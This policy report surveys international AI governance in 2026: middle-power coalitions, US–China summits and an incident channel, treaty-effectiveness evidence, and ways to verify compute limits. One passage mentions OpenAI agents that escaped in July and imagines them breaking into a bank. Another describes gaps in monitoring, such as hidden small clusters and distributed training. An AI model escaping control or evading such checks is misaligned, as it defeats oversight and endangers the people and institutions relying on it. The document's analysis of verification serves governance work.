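Support for such groups has grown as middle powers have come to trust the United States less. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers must act together, because those not at the table are "on the menu". Speakers in a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* wanted these states to help overcome a patchwork of nonbinding national approaches to risk, and suggested an international centre for responding to incidents.

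A coalition could use its combined weight in several ways:

- **As customers.** Members apply the same testing and reporting duties to every model sold in their markets. The EU's size makes this the most promising option, since American developers already adjust to its rules.
- **As builders.** Members pool money, chips and researchers to test foreign models or develop their own. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that developing AI has become so demanding that it may take coalitions of countries or major stakeholders.
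- **As suppliers.** Members hold back something that the leaders need until they accept the rules. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

The last option is weaker than it looks, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. Leicht observes that India and the EU barely resisted American limits on their access to chips, which suggests that few middle powers would risk a confrontation. Building a rival frontier model could also add another competitor to the race. Pooling resources for testing avoids both problems.

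The closest thing to such a coalition so far is very small. On 12 November 2026, Britain and Norway signed the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which they agreed only to explore cooperation. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Cooperation could include sharing good practice in testing and evaluation between their AI institutes. It could also include finding ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to strengthen cooperation in international forums, which could connect Norway's Call for Control with Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

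### What countries without frontier developers want

Countries without frontier developers want computing power, skills and a voice. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Many of the best-trained specialists leave for richer countries. A speaker in Geneva, quoted in a UN transcript, said that Africa attracted 3% of global data-centre investment in 2024.

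The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. These countries can still be harmed by decisions made elsewhere. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Foreign users had no say in the order or its reversal. A government that saw this may reasonably want guaranteed access before it accepts new restrictions.

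Groups from the Global South differ in what they ask for. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that existing commitments need financing and measurable progress. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, asked for agreed "red lines", uses of AI that governments would treat as unacceptable. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, question whether more access to AI is always good and ask who profits when an unreliable technology spreads.

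Capacity and safety also conflict less than the consultation suggests. According to the UN panel, models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may miss local forms of abuse, such as scams on East African mobile-money services. A regional institute that could test models in those languages would serve both aims. An agreement could fund such institutes through benefit-sharing clauses.

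The consent of these countries matters for practical reasons as well as fairness. Criminals can operate from a state that has no duty to investigate them, and a developer facing strict rules could move some of its work to a data centre in a country without any. The first signs of a new attack may appear in a country that has no channel for reporting them. These states also have a majority in the General Assembly and can use it against rules that others wrote. Oweke cites taxation, where many developing countries considered the OECD's rules on sharing tax revenue unfair and turned to the UN for a separate convention. A small group that ignores outsiders may therefore agree on rules two years sooner but have to defend them against a rival text for much longer than that.

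### Companies at the table

France invited the heads of leading AI companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members that puts presidents alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The trade association CCIA (2026) wanted industry to take part in the UN Dialogue "on equal footing with governments", so that experience of building and deploying AI would inform the discussion.

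Companies know things that governments don't, such as whether a test is feasible, what it would cost and how a model behaves before release. They would also have to carry out most of the duties in any agreement. In the talks that led to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies opened plants for trial inspections, which helped negotiators design rules that protected trade secrets.

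But a company that helps write its own obligations has an interest in keeping them light, and would be expected to favor wording like the Paris Call's promise of outside evaluation "where appropriate." Smaller firms and people harmed by AI rarely get the same access to heads of government. Aneja and Gupta add that the Geneva discussions seldom made clear who was responsible for the harms they described. By contrast, the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty requires states to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

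AI is closer to chemicals than to tobacco, because governments want the industry to continue and need its help with inspections. Companies could therefore give evidence, comment publicly on drafts and host trial inspections. Governments should write the obligations without company representatives present, and companies should have no vote on them. CCIA's request for equal footing goes too far, since companies can't ratify a treaty and don't answer to voters.

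### Matching the forum to the duty

Choosing a forum is easier once the organiser has decided what the agreement should require. The organiser can then list the states without which those requirements would be pointless and look for the smallest forum that includes them.

| Purpose | States needed at the start | Suitable forum |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training frontier models | United States and China | Direct talks, opened later to other states with large data centres |
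| Incident reporting and emergency contacts | A few willing states, preferably including one with a frontier developer | A new small group that builds on the OECD's work |
| Independent tests before a model is sold | Large markets, above all the EU | A coalition of customers |
| Money, chips and training for poorer countries | Donors and recipients | United Nations |

Judging by the Ottawa process, an organiser in any forum is more likely to succeed by fixing a signing date early, asking states to endorse the aim before they join the drafting, and letting a large majority decide. A small group should publish its terms for new members on the first day and let outsiders comment while the text can still change. If it plans to bring the text to the UN later, it needs developing countries among its founders, because they will have to persuade the rest.

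Forum-shopping means moving an issue to whichever forum is most likely to give the answer one wants. Canada did this openly in 1996, and it led to a stronger rule. In January 1997 the United States proposed to pursue a mine ban in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva instead. Its reason was respectable, since Russia and China were members there, but that body needs consensus and never began negotiations on mines. Some signs suggest that a proposed move will delay or weaken an agreement:

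- A government asks to move the talks just as the draft begins to require something of it.
- The preferred forum needs unanimity and includes a state that is certain to refuse.
- The sponsors cannot name a decision that the new forum could take and existing ones could not.
- Ministers repeat in one forum a promise they have already made in another, with a later date.

Duplication results more often from institutional rivalry than from a plan to obstruct. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations by fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their own. AI incident reporting is already at risk of duplication, because the OECD has a taxonomy of incidents while the EU and California have their own reporting rules. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues warned that incompatible methods could make the data hard to compare. The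 OECD (2026) offered its incident data to the UN Dialogue as a shared basis for choosing priorities. Members of a new agreement could go further and accept reports in one common format, so that a developer would file once and every member would receive the same warning.

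## Bringing in the United States and China

A coalition of willing states can share incident reports and test the models its members buy, but it can't limit how developers train the most capable models. Nearly all of that training happens in the United States and China, which have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones.

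Either country could wreck an agreement on its own. American companies could keep building more powerful models while everyone else held back. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models, and a later agreement could not recall copies people had already downloaded. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes open-source AI as Beijing's way of courting the rest of the world.

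### What Washington wants

The voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which officials designate through a classified process. Tanner and colleagues note that the order never mentions testing, so it is unclear what officials should do with the access. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers, but its parent agency has only a consulting role under the order.

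Another country would struggle to build a shared capability threshold on this order, because it can't see how Washington decides which models to cover.

Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum that promotes the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that refuses military uses on safety grounds could therefore lose its government contracts.

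The administration rejects a standing requirement to seek approval, but its export-control order against Anthropic that month showed that it can still stop a model when it wants to.

The United States has voted against the UN's scientific panel and warned the Security Council about "global governance". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He accepted, however, that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management.

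The administration's main international project on AI is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, including the EU, the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan, and 35 countries signed a separate statement in favour of growth. The State Department is also offering $1 million to $50 million per project for a platform that would record where shipments of chips and minerals come from, starting with Panama's ports. The platform is meant to speed up trade, but records of where advanced chips go could also help governments check compliance with a future limit on AI training.

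The new Congress could change some of this from January 2027. Its Democratic majorities could try to make testing compulsory and write chip controls into law, so that a president could not trade the controls away in talks with Beijing. Democrats may be keener than Trump to regulate AI at home, but they may still not give him the Senate votes for a treaty. When Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the Democrats' Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the meeting "a historic embarrassment", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

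### What Beijing wants

China supports international AI rules in principle. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference a year earlier. Xi promoted it at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, and the organisation will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. China's planning ministry also released an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance. Tanner and colleagues name two others, computing and open ecosystems, which are about spreading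 the technology. This focus suits the many governments that rank capacity-building first, but so far it offers little to a state that wants limits on frontier models.

At home, China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules are binding but largely concern content, including political content. They do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover much of the stage at which a dangerous ability would first appear. A safety framework that Chinese standards officials issued in September 2025 discusses loss of human control, but it is voluntary.

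China's actions also fall short of its statements. Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, yet Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks by June 2026. Beijing has also shown little interest in negotiating limits on weapons. It has consistently rejected three-way nuclear reduction talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could easily make the same argument about AI, since equal limits on new computing power would preserve an American lead of five to one.

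### Three summits in 2026 and a fourth to come

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May began the year's talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described a more pragmatic approach to AI emerging from the visit. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the two sides had signed nothing and that the AI chips Washington had licensed for China were still not being shipped.

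In September, US and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. The two governments had met about AI once before, in Geneva in 2024 under President Biden. The new talks were part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Including AI in those consultations gives it a regular place in the relationship, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the safety talks too.

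The accounts of the Washington summit on 24 September seem to contradict each other. That morning Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for human control in his opening remarks. The next day the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the incident channel and said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

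Yet Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both descriptions can be right, because the governments agreed to keep talking and to set up an emergency line, but not to limit anything.

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said China had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) still had Xi referring to "artificial intelligence" in November. A binding text would need to settle the terminology, since nobody has reported an incident involving superintelligence in the usual sense.

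On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

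The evidence for this military understanding is weaker than for the incident channel. The details come from Bessent, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as described by EconoTimes, contains no specific safety mechanism. Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version humans take part in "any military decisions", while in the other no "major military operation" starts without a human. The second version would let a machine choose the target of a smaller strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

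It goes further than the last such statement. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's tone has also changed. After Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good. But the declaration they issued with Putin that day has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear risk. AI does not appear in the published text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

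Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for this meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). That leaves the two leaders free to discuss AI, but they also have to finish a deal on tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

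### How the incident channel compares with an arms agreement

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a useful comparison because two hostile powers agreed to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

| | US–China incident channel | 1987 missile treaty |
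|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Serious incidents", with no published definition | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| What each side must do | Alert the other | Destroy all such missiles and build no more |
| How the other side can check | No published procedure | Exchange of data and inspections on site |
| Who runs it | Not public | Named centres in Washington and Moscow, and a joint commission |
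| Legal form | Political understanding | Treaty that the US Senate approved by 93 votes to 5 |

The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings, so it is fairer to compare it with smaller agreements from the Cold War. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Neither agreement removed any weapons, but both specified what each side had to tell the other.

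Plans for the AI channel are even less detailed. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Even a basic agreement to notify each other of AI incidents could be valuable. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have suspected an attack by the US government, and a quick, credible warning could have prevented retaliation. However, a failure to notify would be harder to detect than it is for missile launches, which satellites can see. An AI system's escape inside a private data centre may leave no trace abroad, and a government will be tempted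 to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

A communication channel also works only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The following year, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### Does rivalry rule out restraint?

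Mistrust is the most immediate reason to think so. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Michael Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing American developers' most advanced AI on an "industrial scale". Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and expected tighter controls on China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department did tighten them, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

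A second reason is AI's military value. The same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, so a limit on training would also reduce military power. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that "both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," but that both also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

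Fear of falling behind is another obstacle. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Even Dario Amodei, while announcing a slowdown at Anthropic, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

These arguments are strong against a joint limit on training, but weaker against smaller steps. A warning about an escaped AI agent gives away little military advantage. Keeping a human in the decision to launch an attack could slow a military's response somewhat, but it also protects each government from a war that its own software starts by mistake.

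The fear of falling behind also depends on how long the American lead is. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. If he is right, American developers could take a few extra weeks to test a model without losing the lead. A pause of years would have to be mutual, though, because China can also use smuggled or rented chips, and its best models are not nearly as far behind as its chips.

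The main argument for cooperation is that the two countries share some of the same dangers. Analysts who spoke to ABC News said that a terrorist attack using AI could hit either country, and that an uncontrolled system would threaten both. They disagreed about how likely the worst outcome is. The game-theory models of an AI race suggest that a government's view of that likelihood strongly affects how much restraint it will accept.

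The Cold War offers some reason for optimism about agreements between rivals. In Moscow in May 1972, Richard Nixon signed the first limits on nuclear missile launchers, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But the American and Soviet arsenals were large and roughly comparable, and satellites could count the launchers, whereas AI today meets neither condition.

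The closest precedent between the United States and China is less reassuring. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies around that time, although the decline had begun before the deal. The agreement may have helped for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

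Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, concludes that a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but that the two countries may be able to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. That seems right for now, and it fits the results of 2026 well. It also fits the comments of Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Small steps could become a substitute for larger ones, but officials are unlikely to agree on a limit if they have never even exchanged test results.

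### What other countries can bring to bear

Both powers are recruiting partners, which gives other countries some bargaining power. A government that Washington wants in Pax Silica, or that Beijing wants in its new organisation, can ask for something in return, such as a promise to share news of incidents affecting its networks. A country can also join one side's project and still support safety rules. Kazakhstan, for example, has signed both Pax Silica's declaration and the Norwegian–Finnish Call for Control.

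Restricting market access to developers who meet a condition works best when the market is large, like the EU's, and the condition is modest. A developer would probably accept a safety test, but might leave the market rather than stop training its next model. Restricting access is also less effective for models that anyone can download for free, because there may be no seller to exclude.

**Supply chains** offer stronger leverage, but using it is more dangerous. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronics, after American tariffs in 2025, and Washington was still asking for normal shipments at the September summit. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory they need. But both depend on American military protection, as the Netherlands does, so they are unlikely to threaten to cut off supplies over AI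 safety. Pressure through chips also becomes less effective the more it is used. Bessent reports that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, the best American chip they can still buy, as China builds its own.

Energy can give host countries leverage because developers need sites with plenty of electricity. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Host countries may also know who rents their computers, which is information the US government needs to enforce its new restrictions. A host could require every tenant to report incidents, but it would also need American permission to import the chips, which limits the demands it can make.

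**Talent** is hard for governments to use as a threat, because researchers choose where they live. But it does connect the United States and China. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Other countries can attract safety researchers from both and give them a place to work together. Singapore did something similar in 2025, when it hosted scientists from both countries who agreed on a list of research priorities.

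**Technical proposals** may be the most promising contribution, since they help both powers without threatening either. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, a group of scientific experts in Geneva began working out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect secret nuclear tests. Negotiators drew on two decades of this work when they wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Technical work doesn't guarantee political consent, however, and the United States and China have both signed the treaty but never ratified it.

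A group of middle powers could draft a definition of a serious AI incident, a standard alert form and a set of tests that work in English and Chinese. They could start by asking the American standards centre and a Chinese government-backed institute to try the same tests on the same model. The Chinese institute launched an initiative on shared model evaluation in July. The trial would have little political downside, and each side would learn whether it could trust the other's measurements.

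### What would count as real movement

The Miami meeting is an early test. The two governments would make real progress by publishing a short text that names the offices at each end of the incident channel, defines a serious incident and sets a time limit for reporting one. Another statement that humans should stay in control would add very little. A rehearsal would show that the channel works, and the first genuine warning would be better evidence, especially if it embarrassed the government that sent it.

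The channel should also stay open during disputes between the two governments. If Beijing keeps responding after Washington imposes new chip controls or sells weapons to Taiwan, the channel has become more than a gesture of goodwill between two leaders. Separating the AI talks from the trade negotiations would help keep it open.

Changes in domestic rules would be stronger evidence than anything the leaders say about each other. China could extend its security assessments to powerful models that companies use only internally. The United States could turn its 30 days of voluntary access into a required test with published criteria. If each government made its step conditional on the other's, the two countries would have negotiated their first restraint on frontier AI.

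## What an agreement must contain to change behaviour

Governments that agree to negotiate on frontier AI still have to decide what duties, checks and penalties an agreement should include. Most past treaties whose effects researchers have measured seem to have changed little.

### The evidence on treaties in general

The broadest evidence is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which team member Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified treaties' effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

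The studies looked at very different outcomes, from trade to child labour, so the team made them comparable by converting each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic above roughly 2 means chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average. In those five areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance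 are probably not worth the effort without enforcement. They also report that treaties from smaller negotiating forums did better, and that effects were larger at signing than after ratification.

Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because trading partners can enforce the rules themselves. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a direct interest in the others' compliance. Frontier AI is much closer to disarmament, where independent inspection is important because one state's breach can endanger everybody.

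The study's averages are hard to take literally because a Z-statistic mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 scores 5, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 8 scores only 1.25. Trade produces plentiful data, so better measurement may explain part of the gap between trade and security. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied some treaties too little to show whether they work.

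It is also hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. The study's worst performer was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has joined, so there are almost no non-members to compare its members with. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and some repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic credit. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) calls this selection bias "very real" but argues that a treaty can attract states that would comply anyway and still constrain them. Henrik and Noelle Selin, who study environmental treaties, raised a similar problem in a lecture summarised by Talkova. Carbon emissions have not fallen as governments intended, but they might have risen further without the Paris Agreement.

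The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Adding a penalty clause to an AI treaty might therefore achieve less than the averages suggest. Still, given the study's results, the burden of proof is on anyone who expects transparency alone to change what AI developers do.

### A duty precise enough to break

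The Paris Call's promise of outside evaluation "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. Negotiators could instead require developers to give independent testers at least 30 days with any model above a stated size before anyone else uses it. An inspector could tell from the dates alone whether a developer had broken that rule.

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments don't need exact rules before they start talking, because countries that share clear goals usually end up with strong treaties. This is a fair reply to people who refuse to negotiate without a finished text, but the final text must still define which models it covers.

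Most laws and proposals define the AI models they cover by the computing power used in training. This is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and developers can estimate the total before training begins. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments use this figure as a proxy for a model's capabilities because they often learn what it can do only after training, when somebody may already have stolen it. Belfield treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, while the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25.

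A fixed computation threshold goes out of date quickly. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, far below both the 10^26 and 10^25 thresholds.

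A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is defined by the danger itself, such as a model's ability to give useful help with making a biological weapon. But members have to agree on the test, and a model can fail it only after it has been built. The two kinds of threshold work best together. Developers would have to test any model above a set amount of computing power, and the results would determine whether they need stronger safeguards or have to stop.

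The agreement must define reporting duties just as precisely, stating what counts as an incident, who must be told, how soon, and which records the developer has to keep. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the nuclear conventions on early notification and assistance, which states adopted five months after Chernobyl. AI incidents will be harder to define than a release of radiation, so the agreement should include examples.

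### What members could check today

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals that rely on controlling AI chips. They divide the work into three tasks: making sure chips in known data centres are not used for anything forbidden, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible but conclude that the third becomes impossible as the forbidden facilities get smaller.

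| What members want to know | Available methods | How well they work now |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite images, building permits, electricity use | Well |
| Where new advanced chips go | Tracking from the few factories that make them | Feasible if the producing countries cooperate |
| What chips in a known data centre are doing | Inspectors, cameras, power readings, repeating declared work | Partly, with a lot of access |
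| What a model can do | Tests by outside evaluators | Well enough to be useful, if the developer cooperates |
| Whether a secret project exists | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now, but never certain |
| Where small hidden sites are | Mostly tips and intelligence | Poorly |
| Every use of a finished model | New or modified chips | Not feasible yet |

Chips are easier to control than most technology because few firms can make them, but those already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres gave the location of only 15% of the chips. A government with inspectors and spies could do much better than a small group using public sources, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have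 no known owner.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which explains the limit. But a data centre with just under 10,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could pass that threshold in about three days.

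Developers can also spread training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections for hidden clusters are becoming less useful as this method becomes more successful, but that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements could still work. It also proposes a check used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant's layout with its declared design. The same check could reveal a hidden room in a data centre.

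Evaluators can learn a lot by prompting a model, and more if they can examine its weights. Belfield thinks independent tests may eventually require access to the weights. But a good test result doesn't prove that the company uses the same version internally, or that it has no stronger model. An agreement would have to give evaluators access to models that a company runs only in-house, along with records showing that the tested version is the one in use.

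**Whistleblowers** and interviews require no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers them critical to any agreement in the near future. They would also help verify limits on research, which satellites cannot detect. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work. But whistleblower protections are worth little in a country where talking to foreign inspectors can lead to prison.

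### Inspections without giving away secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also see how a company trains its models. A leak could help a competitor, or help a thief steal the weights and defeat the purpose of the agreement. Governments will worry even more about data centres that serve their armed forces.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer called managed access, under which a plant may cover equipment or switch off screens during an inspection but must show its compliance in some other way. Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development recommends building AI data centres apart from other computers and military sites, so that inspectors have no reason to access either. New data centres could follow this advice at little cost, but existing ones often mix different customers' work.

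Engineers are also trying to let an inspector check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a method for the traffic between a data centre and the outside world:

1. Devices on every cable compute a fingerprint of the data that enter or leave. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data, but any change in the data would change it.
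2. An auditor later picks some of the fingerprints and demands the matching data.
3. The operator sends those data to a secure facility, which checks them against the rules without showing them to the auditor.

An operator who substituted harmless data would produce the wrong fingerprint. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is tiny compared with the price of a data centre, so governments could pay for a trial long before they agree on a treaty. The method would not detect a cable the operator had hidden.

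Chips that can prove what software they have run would make inspections much less intrusive. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could serve as a basis for this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that it still needs research before governments could rely on it. An agreement in the next year or two would therefore need inspectors on site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of inspectors affects both security and political acceptance, and that countries won't trust one another to police themselves.

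### How the Montreal Protocol worked

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It is the best-known success among environmental treaties. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* records that 24 countries negotiated it and that every UN member later ratified it. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

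**Trade limits** made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. From 1990, members banned imports of CFCs from non-members. They later banned exports of CFCs to non-members, and imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers unless it showed that it met the treaty's limits anyway.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund dealt with the objection that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. The protocol already gave poorer countries with low CFC consumption ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out at first because replacing CFCs would have cost them money and made them dependent on foreign patents. In 1990 members created the fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Its board has equal numbers of rich and poor countries. China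 joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since paid out billions of dollars.

The Montreal Protocol's **adjustment procedure** lets members tighten the limits without a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without ratification. The 1987 text required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs. Members used the procedure in 1990 to agree on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that states must ratify.

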